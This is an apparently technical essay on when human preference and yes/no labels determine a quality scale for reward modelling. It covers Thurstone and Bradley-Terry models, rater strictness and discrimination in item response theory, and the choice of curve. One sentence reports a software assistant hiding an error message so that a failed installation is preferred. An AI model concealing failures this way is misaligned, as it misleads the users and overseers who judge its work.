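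Connectivity fails systematically in ordinary preference data because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Annotators don't compare an answer about South Africa with a poem about autumn, so no comparisons link the rewards for one prompt to those for another. Suppose two answers about South Africa have rewards of 4 and 3, and two poems about autumn have rewards of 1 and 0. Changing the poems' rewards to 11 and 10 doesn't affect the predicted choices. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that adding any constant that depends only on the prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry penalty nor the ranking of responses within a prompt. Depending on these constants, differences between prompts can account for anywhere from none to nearly all of the total variation in reward.

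Even unlimited choices between responses to the same prompt would not show whether the policy answered one prompt better than another. Yes/no verdicts on single responses could show this if the judge applied the same cutoff to both prompts. The unit of the scale may also differ between prompts, because differences on each prompt are expressed as multiples of the judgment noise on that prompt. If people judge factual answers more consistently than poems, a gap of 1 represents a smaller difference in quality for factual answers than for poems.

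### A check on triples

Unlike pass rates on single responses, choices can contradict the model. Three responses have three choice probabilities but only two independent differences.

Write *d*<sub>AB</sub> for the difference that corresponds to the probability of A over B. For Case V, up to the unit, it is Φ<sup>−1</sup> of that probability, and for Bradley-Terry it is the logarithm of the odds. If all three responses lie on one line, then

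*d*<sub>AB</sub> + *d*<sub>BC</sub> + *d*<sub>CA</sub> = (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>) + (*q*<sub>B</sub> − *q*<sub>C</sub>) + (*q*<sub>C</sub> − *q*<sub>A</sub>) = 0.

The converse also holds when every pair has been compared. If the differences around every triple sum to zero, we can place any response at 0 and each of the others at its difference from that response, and these positions reproduce every choice probability.

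Cattelan reports a survey in which 303 students in Vienna were asked, for every pair among six universities, which one they would prefer for a semester abroad. The first row of the table shows shares from this survey. When a student had no preference, the answer counts as half a choice for each university, following Cattelan's method. The second row is a constructed example.

| Items | First over second | Second over third | Third over first | Sum of differences |
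|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, Paris, Milan | 66% (0.40) | 65% (0.38) | 23% (−0.75) | 0.03 |
| Responses A, B, C | 77% (0.74) | 77% (0.74) | 20% (−0.84) | 0.64 |

The numbers in brackets are the values of Φ<sup>−1</sup>. The university data fit Case V. From the first two comparisons, it predicts that 78% of students would prefer London to Milan, and 77% did. If the answers were independent, the sum would have a standard error of about 0.14, so 0.03 is well within sampling error.

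The constructed triple fails because two steps of 0.74 imply that A should beat C 93% of the time, but A does so only 80% of the time. With 300 choices per pair, the sum would be more than four standard errors from zero. The logistic curve predicts 92%, which is also too high. Yet the choices give a consistent ranking. A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C, which satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, the strictest of three consistency conditions that Cattelan lists. A set of choices can therefore support an order without supporting distances under either curve.

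One explanation for such failures is that items differ in several respects, and different respects decide different comparisons. Judges might choose between A and B on accuracy but between A and C on tone. In an extreme case, the choices form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Pooling people with different preferences can produce a cycle even if each person is consistent, and no single reward can then match all the majority choices.

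Checking whether choice probabilities fit a scale requires at least three responses to the same prompt, with repeated judgments of every pair. With only two responses per prompt, each pair's choice probability would fit a scale no matter how people chose.

### Tests on real choices

In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone tested Case V on choices by 250 high-school pupils in Chicago. For each of the 78 pairs among 13 nationalities, the pupils underlined the one they would rather associate with. Thurstone fitted a position for each nationality and compared the predicted proportions with the observed ones. For Canadians against Spaniards, for example, Case V predicted 0.825 and the observed proportion was 0.799. The average error over all pairs was 0.0355, and it fell to 0.0249 when he let the noise differ between nationalities.

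Extra parameters usually improve a fit, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the noise was unequal. But with 250 pupils, sampling alone would produce an average error of at most about 0.025. The unequal-noise model's error is close to that, while Case V's is clearly higher. Case V also fitted worst for the group toward which the pupils' attitudes varied most, by Thurstone's estimate.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a formal test for the whole family of models that Cattelan describes. The test splits the choices on each pair in half and fits one score per item to the first half. It then uses the second half to estimate the total squared gap between the true choice probabilities and those the scores predict, correcting for sampling noise. They set the threshold for too large a gap by simulating data from models that fit exactly and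 taking the value that only 5% of the simulations exceeded.

The test was applied to human votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare the answers of two language models. It used the most frequently compared language models, from 5 to 21 at a time, with at most 200 votes per pair. For small groups, about 10% of the random splits exceeded the threshold. Thurstone's model fitted well with 9 language models, but the votes departed significantly from it with 21, where about 60% of the splits exceeded the threshold. Bradley-Terry showed the same pattern.

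Some of this increase may reflect a more sensitive test. Makur and Singh prove that the smallest detectable departure shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nk*), where *n* is the number of items and *k* is the number of comparisons per pair. Going from 9 to 21 models at the same *k* therefore makes the smallest detectable departure about a third smaller. The good fit with 9 models may only mean that the departures were too small to detect.

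The order of presentation may also have worsened the fit. Makur and Singh kept "model 1 shown first" separate from "model 2 shown first", but the tested models predict the same result for both. If voters favour the first answer they see, these models will fit worse even when quality lies on a single scale. Hunter describes an extension for sports that gives the home team an extra multiplier, and a similar term could account for a preference for the first answer.

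These votes are binary human judgments, as in reward learning, but each score is for a language model and averages over many prompts, while a reward model scores individual responses. The average quality of 9 models could fit a line even if the responses to a particular prompt did not, and the reverse is also possible.

### When a pair is hard to judge

Annotators who compare two long mathematical proofs may split almost evenly because the proofs are about equally good, or because one is much better but few people can tell. Case V and Bradley-Terry assume that noise is the same for every pair, so under either model an almost even split always means that the proofs are about equally good.

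*Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, of which B and C are equally good and both are better than A, but C is much harder to judge. For instance, if A lies at 0 and both B and C lie at 2, with noise of 1 for A and B and 3 for C, judges would prefer B to A 92% of the time but C to A only 74%. Someone who assumed noise of 1 for all three would infer from the 74% that C is about 0.9 above A, less than half the true distance.

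If annotators had compared only A and C, we couldn't detect the mistake from the data. With all three pairs, the triple fails the check. B and C split evenly, which implies they are equally good, yet B beats A far more often than C does. Unequal noise can therefore sometimes be detected from choices, but a failed triple isn't enough to identify the cause, because judges who switched criteria between comparisons could produce the same percentages.

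Estimating a separate noise level for each response requires more comparisons and an assumption about correlation. If the errors are independent, four responses supply six proportions for six unknowns, and Thurstone gave four as the minimum. Without independence, even unlimited comparisons of any number of responses cannot determine the individual noise levels, because noise affects choices only through the variance of the difference between two impressions. Cattelan gives an example with three items. In one version, each item has an error variance of 1 and the errors are independent. In the other, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and some of the errors are correlated. The variance of every difference is 2 in both versions, so they predict identical choices. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, works out which patterns of noise are equivalent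 in this way to Case V and to the version with unequal independent noise.

Unequal noise distorts the order of responses less than the distances between them. Under Thurstone's law, the better response wins more than half the time however noisy the impressions are, because the noise divides the difference between the responses but can't change its sign. Unequal noise can reverse the order given by pass rates, and choices preserve the order only if errors average out. Lang and colleagues describe a case where they don't. A software assistant hides an error message, so a person who sees only the output prefers the failed installation to one that reported its error. The same mistake recurs in every such comparison, so collecting more of them would only reinforce the wrong order.

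*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own mean and noise level, and shows that choices alone do not determine both. It solves this by also using the probability that a response's quality exceeds each of two thresholds. The second threshold makes the noise level identifiable, as a third rating grade does. In simulations, the method recovered both quantities, while methods that used only preferences did not.

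## When can a rater's strictness and discrimination be separated from quality?

Labels on a large set of responses usually come from many people, who differ in their cutoffs and noise. When a response fails, it may be poor, or its rater may be strict. Exams have the same problem, because a wrong answer can mean a weak student or a hard question. Psychometricians developed item response theory partly to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty.

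In the basic model that Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review, each examinee has one number for ability, and each question has a curve that links ability to the chance of a correct answer. For labels, responses take the place of examinees and raters take the place of questions. Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025), in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment*, make this substitution for examiners who pass or fail students. The chance that a rater says yes to a response is

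P(yes) = F(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the quality of the response and F is the link function. The rater's strictness *b* is the quality at which the rater says yes half the time. The rater's discrimination *a* is how steeply the chance of a yes rises around that point. Pavlech and Martinková (2024), in *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis*, give the formula in this form for test questions.

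Suppose two raters both have a strictness of 0, and F is the normal cumulative distribution function. The first, with a discrimination of 2, passes 84% of responses with a quality of 0.5 and 16% of those with a quality of −0.5. The second, with a discrimination of 0.5, passes 60% and 40%, respectively.

With a normal curve, this is the earlier formula for one judge's pass rate, with *b* as the cutoff and *a* as 1 divided by the noise. The noise can now differ between raters, but the model still assumes each rater's noise is the same for every response. When a rater chooses between two responses, the cutoff cancels, so the model has a discrimination parameter for each rater but no strictness parameter.

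### One shift and one rescaling

As with a single judge, the labels don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every quality and strictness leaves *a*(θ − *b*) unchanged, as does multiplying every quality and strictness by 4 and dividing every discrimination by 4.

Paganin, Paciorek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models*, list several conventions for fixing the scale's zero and unit. The traditional one assumes that the latent trait has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another makes the strictnesses average 0 and the discriminations multiply to 1. Political scientists often fix the positions of two individuals instead. The choice changes what the numbers mean but not how well the model fits. Under the traditional convention, zero is the average quality of the responses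 in the data. A developer who refitted the model to each month's responses would therefore find an average quality of 0 every month, even if the policy had improved.

If these are the only free changes, the qualities form an interval scale, and the raters' strictnesses lie on the same scale. The unit of discrimination is arbitrary, but the ratios between raters' discriminations are fixed, so a rater who is twice as discriminating as another under one convention is twice as discriminating under all of them.

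Reversing the sign of every quality, strictness and discrimination also preserves the probabilities, but the worst responses then rank highest and every rater prefers bad ones. Analysts rule out this solution by requiring discriminations to be positive. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) describe the same pair of solutions, one with cooperative raters and one with adversarial raters, for models that sort items into two hidden categories. The labels alone can't determine which is right. Han and colleagues impose the cooperative solution, but warn against doing so if some raters are adversarial.

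### Counting yeses or weighting them

The Rasch model, named after Georg Rasch, uses the logistic curve and gives every rater a discrimination of 1:

P(yes) = e<sup>θ − *b*</sup> / (1 + e<sup>θ − *b*</sup>).

The odds of a yes are therefore e<sup>θ − *b*</sup>. In the two-parameter logistic model, each rater also has their own discrimination *a*, and the odds are e<sup>*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>.

Under the Rasch model, the number of yeses holds all the information that the labels contain about a response's quality. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, label the same response and exactly one of them says yes. The odds that it was Ana are her odds of a yes divided by Ben's:

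e<sup>θ − *b*<sub>Ana</sub></sup> / e<sup>θ − *b*<sub>Ben</sub></sup> = e<sup>*b*<sub>Ben</sub> − *b*<sub>Ana</sub></sup>.

Under the Rasch model, the quality θ cancels once the number of raters who said yes is known, so learning which of them said yes gives information about the raters but none about the response. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, note that the argument also works in reverse. Gerhard Fischer derived the Rasch model from a few general assumptions and the requirement that this count contain all the information the judgments give about θ.

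Under the Rasch model, a response that only Ben passes gets the same quality estimate as one that only Ana passes, even if Ben is much stricter. A pass from a strict rater is stronger evidence of quality, but the response has also failed with a lenient rater, and that counts against it by exactly as much. Pass counts are only comparable when the same raters label every response. Otherwise a response could score well because it happened to get lenient raters.

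In the two-parameter model, the ratio of Ana's odds of saying yes to Ben's contains the factor e<sup>(*a*<sub>Ana</sub> − *a*<sub>Ben</sub>)θ</sup>. If Ana is more discriminating, this factor rises with quality, so a yes from her alone suggests a better response than a yes from Ben alone. Each yes is therefore weighted by the rater's discrimination, and the sum of these weights replaces the simple count of yeses.

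The Rasch model doesn't distinguish a skilled rater from a careless one. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same batch of responses. Ana mostly passes the better half, while Ben tosses a coin for each response. Both pass about 50%, so the model gives them the same strictness and treats their labels as equally informative. Wang and colleagues criticise strictness-only models for this reason. If the model also estimated each rater's discrimination, Ben's would be near zero and his labels would barely affect the quality estimates.

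According to *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, the Rasch model, which omits the extra parameter, can estimate difficulties more precisely from small samples, though unequal discriminations may bias its estimates of the average and spread of the latent variable. Sijtsma and colleagues say the Rasch model usually fits badly, and people disagree about what to do when it does. Most users of item response theory add parameters until the model fits. According to Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, the Rasch tradition instead requires the data to fit the model. Its followers treat a misfit as a sign that something is wrong with the raters, the questions or the concept, and they try to fix the problem. This approach makes more sense for a developer who can retrain annotators or rewrite the guidelines than for one who has only a finished dataset.

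Counting a response's yeses is still useful when raters differ in discrimination. Sijtsma and colleagues cite a proof by Grayson that responses with more yeses are better on average if the raters' answers depend on a single quality and each rater's chance of a yes never falls as quality rises. The proof covers the Rasch and two-parameter models and many less restrictive ones. The count therefore orders responses reasonably well, although it may misplace particular pairs.

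Strictness also affects which responses a rater is useful for judging. Wang and colleagues show that a yes/no label carries the most information about responses near the rater's cutoff. Under the Rasch model, a rater whose cutoff is three units below a response provides less than a fifth as much information about it as a rater whose cutoff matches it. If all the raters were lenient, their labels would therefore provide little information about which of two excellent answers is better.

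### Why two raters are not enough

Two raters are too few to separate strictness and discrimination from quality when each rater labels a response only once, as is normal. The data from Ana and Ben then consist of four shares: the responses that both pass, that only Ana passes, that only Ben passes and that neither passes. The shares add up to 1, so they supply three independent numbers. The model has four unknowns, a strictness and a discrimination for each rater, even after a convention has fixed the scale's zero and unit. Two raters would be more than enough if they could label each response thousands of times without remembering it, because one rater's pass rates would place the responses on a scale and the other's could then be compared with those positions.

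To see what is missing, suppose that quality follows a bell curve across responses, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Write a rater's impression of a response as

*S* = λθ + ε,

where the loading λ measures how closely the impression follows quality, and ε is normal noise. This is the equation that Cole used for rubric criteria. Here *S* also has a standard deviation of 1, so the noise has a variance of 1 − λ². The rater says yes when *S* exceeds a cutoff τ.

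If the noise in Ana's impressions is unrelated to the noise in Ben's, their impressions are correlated only because both depend on quality, and the correlation is the product of the two loadings, λ<sub>Ana</sub>λ<sub>Ben</sub>.

Nobody observes these impressions, but if they are jointly normal, the yes/no labels determine their correlation. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which converts each rater's pass rate into a cutoff and then finds the correlation that best reproduces the four shares. The result is the tetrachoric correlation, and *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) explains that only one value fits the shares exactly. For example, if Ana and Ben each pass half of the responses and agree on 66% of them, the correlation between their impressions is 0.48. The method gives no correlation for a rater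 who says yes to everything. Without normality, the same shares are compatible with a range of correlations. *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data* (Moss and Grønneberg, 2023) examines this problem.

A correlation of 0.48 could come from loadings of 0.8 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben, but also from 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.5 and 0.96. The two raters' labels therefore show how much they agree but not which is the better judge.

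A third rater, Cleo, settles the question. Suppose her impressions have a correlation of 0.40 with Ana's and 0.30 with Ben's. If she also passes half of the responses, this means that she agrees with Ana on 63% of them and with Ben on 60%. There are now three equations for three loadings:

λ<sub>Ana</sub>λ<sub>Ben</sub> = 0.48, λ<sub>Ana</sub>λ<sub>Cleo</sub> = 0.40, λ<sub>Ben</sub>λ<sub>Cleo</sub> = 0.30.

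Multiplying Ana's two correlations gives λ<sub>Ana</sub>²λ<sub>Ben</sub>λ<sub>Cleo</sub>, and dividing by the correlation between Ben and Cleo leaves only Ana's loading:

λ<sub>Ana</sub>² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64.

Ana's loading is therefore 0.8, if we take it to be positive. Ben's is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, and Cleo's is 0.40/0.8 = 0.5. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (Wermuth and Marchetti, 2013) gives the general form of this solution.

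Pavlech and Martinková give formulas for converting these numbers into item response theory parameters. The discrimination is λ/√(1 − λ²), which is the loading divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and the strictness is τ/λ. Multiplying a discrimination by 1.7 gives its approximate value for a logistic curve. The last column of the table assumes that every rater passes 31% of responses, so τ is 0.5.

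| Rater | Loading | Discrimination, normal curve | Discrimination, logistic curve | Strictness at a 31% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 1.33 | 2.27 | 0.63 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.83 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The three raters pass equally many responses but differ in strictness. More of Cleo's passes are due to noise, so a response has to be better before she has an even chance of passing it. A pass rate alone therefore doesn't determine strictness.

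Ana's discrimination also nearly equals Ben's and Cleo's combined, so the two-parameter logistic model estimates about the same quality for a response that only Ana passes as for one that only Ben and Cleo pass. Counting yeses would put the second response ahead, two to one.

These calculations are sensitive to sampling error. If the three raters label 1,000 responses and each passes half of them, the correlation of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.05. An estimate of 0.25 would raise Ana's estimated discrimination from 1.33 to 1.82.

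Sometimes there is no valid solution. Wermuth and Marchetti give an example in which correlations of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10 imply a loading of 1.73 for one item, although a loading can't exceed 1. Adding a third rater who answers at random also leaves the other two raters' loadings undetermined, because the random rater's correlations with them are zero.

With three raters, the loadings reproduce any valid set of three correlations exactly, so the correlations provide no check on the model. Four raters have six correlations and only four loadings. Suppose a fourth rater, Dev, has a loading of 0.7. His correlations should then be 0.56 with Ana, 0.42 with Ben and 0.35 with Cleo. If we split the four raters into two pairs and multiply the correlations within the pairs, the result should be the same for every split:

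0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168.

Like the check on triples of choices, this can show that one latent scale does not explain the labels.

### When raters share a bias

The derivation assumes local independence, meaning that once the quality of a response is fixed, one rater's label gives no information about another's. This assumption fails if two raters share a taste that the others lack.

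Suppose Ben and Cleo both like a confident tone, which raises the correlation between their impressions from 0.30 to 0.40. The same calculation now gives loadings of 0.69 for Ana, 0.69 for Ben and 0.58 for Cleo. Ana's discrimination drops from 1.33 to 0.96 and Ben's rises from 0.75 to 0.96, so she now seems no better than Ben, even though her judgments haven't changed. A fitted model would also give Ben's taste for confidence more weight.

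Ana, Ben and Cleo's correlations fit this wrong answer perfectly. If Dev doesn't share the taste, adding his labels would reveal the error, because the three products would be unequal (0.168, 0.168 and 0.224). But the model estimates whatever the raters have in common, even if the developer wanted to measure something else. If all the raters like a confident tone, θ partly measures confidence, and adding more raters like them won't reveal it.

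Local independence is also a weak assumption on its own. Wermuth and Marchetti repeat Holland and Rosenbaum's warning that a hidden variable with enough levels can explain any pattern of categorical answers. Local independence can therefore be tested only together with other assumptions, such as that quality is a single number and that the raters' curves have a particular shape.

### When raters share no responses

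Suppose Ana labels one batch and passes 50% of it, while Ben labels another batch and passes 16%. Ben may be stricter, or his batch may be worse. Lowering both his strictness and the quality of every response in his batch by one unit leaves every pass probability unchanged. Each group of raters and responses with no link to the rest can therefore be shifted independently and, in the two-parameter model, rescaled independently too.

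If Ana and Ben label the same responses, we can use their disagreements to estimate how much stricter one is than the other, without knowing how good the responses are. Under the Rasch model, when only one of them says yes, the odds that it was Ana are e<sup>*b*<sub>Ben</sub> − *b*<sub>Ana</sub></sup>, where *b* is a rater's strictness. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with leniency in place of quality. If Ana said yes in 75 of 100 disagreements, we estimate that Ben is stricter by about 1.1 units.

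Raters therefore need to be connected in the same way as responses in choice data, though the connection can run through other raters. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, explain this with examiners of doctors. Four examiners work together at one centre and four others at another. Their marks show who is stricter within each centre, but examiners can be compared between centres only if one of them travels and marks candidates alongside someone from the other group.

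The study applied the idea to 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates, with two examiners watching each encounter. The marks had four levels, from clear fail to clear pass. Differences between examiners accounted for about 12% of the variation that the model attributed to candidates, tasks and examiners. Adjusting for strictness would have passed 2.6% of candidates who had failed and failed 1.5% who had passed. The linking argument applies unchanged to yes/no labels, but the effect may differ in size because these examiners were trained and each candidate's total combined 14 marks.

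Random assignment can replace some of the overlap. McManus and colleagues describe an older study in which one examiner passed 46.3% of 367 candidates, while 66.0% of the other candidates passed. If candidates were assigned to examiners at random, the gap suggests a strict examiner rather than weak candidates. However, random assignment doesn't reveal a rater's discrimination, because a rater who judges a separate batch has only one pass rate from which to estimate both strictness and discrimination.

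At the other extreme, every rater can label every response. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of team creativity, had four people score all submissions. Their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but correcting for these differences left the teams' scores unchanged because the same four people had rated every team. The study used graded scores. With yes/no labels under the Rasch model, a response's estimated quality would depend only on how many yes labels it received, so differences in strictness couldn't change the order. Full overlap requires many labels. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes a design that needs fewer, spreading the work over many different pairs of raters so that their overlaps link the whole group.

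Overlap does not help separate strictness from quality if analysts look only at correlations. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strictly AI judges graded essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges ranged from 30 points more lenient than the human raters to 189 points stricter, but their correlations with human scores did not reveal these differences. Correlations also miss strictness in yes/no labels from people, because a tetrachoric correlation describes how raters' impressions vary together, not where their cutoffs lie. The study also found that some judges' strictness depended on essay quality, though the effect varied between sets of essays. If human raters behave this way, a single strictness value per rater is too simple.

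### Five dentists and 4,000 X-rays

Han and colleagues tested rating models on two datasets of binary human labels. In one, five dentists each labelled roughly 4,000 X-rays for signs of tooth decay. In the other, nearly 200 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged whether one sentence implied another, each labelling some of about 3,000 sentence pairs.

The usual model for such data, by Dawid and Skene, assumes that every item truly belongs to one of two categories. It also assumes that each rater has one accuracy on positive items and another on negative items, and that all items in a category are equally hard. Han and colleagues added parameters for how difficult each item is to classify, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess. They fitted 18 versions and simulated new labels from each to check whether the numbers of positive votes per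 rater and per item resembled those in the real data.

On the X-rays, Dawid and Skene's model reproduced the votes per dentist but not the votes per X-ray (*p* < 0.001), because it predicted too many split votes. Adding only a difficulty parameter for each X-ray gave *p*-values of 0.47 for the votes per dentist and 0.22 for the votes per X-ray.

Suppose five dentists each detect 70% of real cases. If all cases are equally hard, all five will agree on 17% of them. If half the cases are obvious, and each dentist detects 95% of those but only 45% of the rest, the average is still 70%, but all five will agree on 42%. Local independence fails because the two categories leave out difficulty, which affects all the dentists' labels.

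This is evidence from real yes/no labels that sorting items into good and bad loses information. The extended models keep those two categories and add difficulty, so the results are not direct evidence for a continuous scale of quality. A version with only one accuracy per dentist predicted held-out labels much better than any version the paper counts as passing, but it failed the check on votes per X-ray. On the Mechanical Turk data, no version reproduced the votes per item well. Han and colleagues point to the larger number of workers, the few labels from each and the greater share who answered almost at random. Paid annotation of AI responses may resemble the Mechanical Turk data more than the dental data.

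### Adjusted rankings of AI summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI collected for its research on learning from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles on seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers. The analysis estimated each rater's strictness and, separately, their cutoffs between adjacent grades, which showed whether the rater avoided the ends of the scale.

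In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that unusually strict raters, including one who kept to the middle of the scale, had scored one of these two models.

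It's hard to know how much of this reordering comes from accounting for differences between raters. A simpler model with no rater parameters had already produced part of it, moving one of the feedback-trained models up to second place among the language models. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so their strictness should have affected the sources about equally. The researchers fitted the model separately for each source, and a version that included the source as a factor ran into identification problems. Each fit has its own arbitrary zero, so comparing sources requires an assumption that links the zeros, such as that raters were equally strict on average in every fit. The researchers call their results a proof of concept.

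With yes/no labels, the model would reduce to one strictness value per rater, and raters could not favor the middle grades. But each label would carry less information, so estimation would require more ratings. Many summaries in this dataset had only one rater, so overlap between raters was already limited.

### Similar order, different spacing

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The original answers were graded, but the scale that Sachdeva and Boudol used for the human ratings reduces five of the questions to two categories because that improved the measurement, so it rests partly on binary judgments. Here θ is how hateful a comment is, and each question has a difficulty, which is higher when only extreme comments meet its criterion.

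Sachdeva and Boudol also had nine AI models answer the questions for 5,990 of the comments, and fitted a second scale to the AI answers alone, using the same answer categories. The comments fell in nearly the same order on both scales, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The milder questions, such as those about respect and insults, were also similarly spaced in difficulty, but the severe questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the AI scale.

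Sachdeva and Boudol compared the scales by shifting the human difficulties until one question matched, without rescaling them. A difference in overall noise between people and AI models could stretch one scale relative to the other, but it would stretch the milder questions by the same factor, so it doesn't explain a difference that appears only at the severe end. Sachdeva and Boudol's reading of individual disagreements suggests that AI models take the severe questions more literally than people do.

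The comparison between people and AI models shows that a high rank correlation is poor evidence that two scales have the same spacing, and this applies to human labels too. It doesn't show that two groups of human raters would produce different spacings.

The study also found that asking the questions in reverse order made four of the nine AI models significantly stricter, and that most of the models applied different standards to comments about different groups. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier work in which human annotators rated comments differently when the comments targeted a group they identified with. A person's strictness on one kind of response may therefore poorly predict their strictness on another, even when raters have judged many of the same responses.

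## Are equal steps on the fitted scale equal steps in quality?

The Rasch and two-parameter models assume a shape for the curve that links quality to the chance of a yes. If each rater's curve could take any increasing shape, the labels could at best determine the order of the responses, but not the distances between them.

The Rasch model itself has two forms that illustrate this. Besides the usual form, which depends on θ − *b*, Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, gives

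P(yes) = θ\* / (θ\* + *b*\*),

where θ\* is e<sup>θ</sup> and *b*\* is e<sup>*b*</sup>. Suppose three responses lie at 0, 1 and 2 on the usual scale, and a rater has a strictness of 1. The rater passes them 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. On the exponential scale, the responses lie at 1, 2.72 and 7.39, the rater's strictness is 2.72, and the pass rates are the same. The usual scale puts equal steps between the responses. On the exponential scale, the step from the middle response to the best one is 2.7 times the step from the worst to the middle. Labels from other raters wouldn't help, because the two forms agree about every rater.

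The same argument works for any increasing function *g*. We can move every response from θ to *g*(θ) and give each rater a new curve that converts *g*(θ) back to θ and then applies the old curve. Every response keeps its chance of a yes from every rater, so every pattern of labels is as likely as before. Noventa, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*, use the term "empirical indistinguishability" for models that differ in mathematical form but predict the same data.

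The classic demonstration is Lord's (1975) *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*. When Lord fitted logistic curves to six data sets, more difficult questions also tended to have higher discrimination. Changing the ability scale removed the correlation.

Suppose three raters have strictnesses of 0, 1 and 2 and discriminations of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. The stricter raters seem to be better judges. But if we stretch the scale so that a short interval at position θ becomes 1.5<sup>θ</sup> times as long, each rater's curve flattens at the cutoff by the stretch factor there, and all three slopes at the cutoffs become equal. Whether stricter raters discriminate better therefore depends on the scale. Comparing two raters with the same strictness is safer, because any stretch changes their slopes at the cutoff by the same factor.

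Claims about order stay true however we stretch the scale. Chen and colleagues note that when all the curves rise, someone with a higher position has a better chance on every question. Similarly, a response with a higher position has a better chance of a yes from every rater.

### Fixing the curve

Choosing a particular curve, such as the logistic, removes most of this freedom. Suppose two sets of positions and rater parameters give the same probabilities under the same curve F. Since F never takes the same value twice, the expressions inside it must match:

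*a*(θ − *b*) = *a*′(θ′ − *b*′), so θ′ = *b*′ + (*a*/*a*′)(θ − *b*).

This is an affine change, so once the curve is given, the scale is an interval scale.

The spacing still depends on which curve the analyst chose. The table converts the earlier pass rates of 0.50, 0.84 and 0.98 into positions under three curves. The straight line is a model by Lazarsfeld that Birnbaum describes, in which the chance of a yes rises in proportion to the position.

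| Curve | Step from 0.50 to 0.84 | Step from 0.84 to 0.98 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.34 | 0.14 | 1 to 0.41 |
| Normal | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1 to 1.07 |
| Logistic | 1.66 | 2.23 | 1 to 1.35 |

Few people would defend the straight line for pass rates this close to 1, but the normal and logistic curves are both standard and nearly identical. Birnbaum cites a result that they differ by less than 0.01 everywhere if one stretches the normal curve horizontally by a factor of 1.7. Where the normal curve reaches 0.98, the logistic curve is at about 0.97. But both curves are so flat there that a difference of 0.01 covers a lot of the scale, and the disagreement grows further out. Under the normal curve, a step from 0.98 to 0.999 would be about as long as the step from 0.50 to 0.84. Under the logistic curve, it would be 1.8 times as long as that step. A developer who cares about differences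 between very good responses therefore relies on the choice of curve in the range where the data provide the least evidence for it.

With a single rater, the curve is purely a matter of definition. Birnbaum explains that one can assign any increasing series of numbers to groups of test-takers and draw one question's curve through them. The curves of all other questions must then be determined from data. The relation between ability and answers therefore has what Birnbaum calls "an essentially conventional element", but it is only partly conventional.

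Suppose a stricter rater passes the first response in the example 16% of the time and the second 50% of the time. This rater should pass the third about 85% of the time if both raters have normal curves, or about 90% if both have logistic curves. These predictions hold even if the raters differ in discrimination as well as strictness, because the first two pass rates determine both. With a thousand verdicts on the third response, the standard error of its pass rate would be about one percentage point, which is small enough to tell the two predictions apart if the other rates were known exactly.

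A pass rate of 90% would rule out both raters having normal curves, but one could still have a normal curve if the other's had a different shape. Labels can thus favour one shared shape over another, but the analyst has to assume that raters share a shape on the true scale of quality.

### Fixing the distribution

An analyst can also leave the curves free and assume a distribution for quality across responses. Douglas proved in 2001 that this nearly determines the curves when there are many questions, and the statistician Yinqiu He (2023), in *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models*, extended the proof to most of the standard models. Applied to raters and responses, the theorem has four conditions:

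- Quality is a single number, and raters' labels are independent once it is fixed.
- Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a response's position is its percentile.
- Each rater's curve is smooth and rising. Over any range that stays away from 0 and 1, the slopes of all the curves lie between two positive limits that don't depend on the rater or the number of raters.
- Each curve levels off towards a lower limit at 0 and an upper limit at 1, and no rater's curve does so arbitrarily late.

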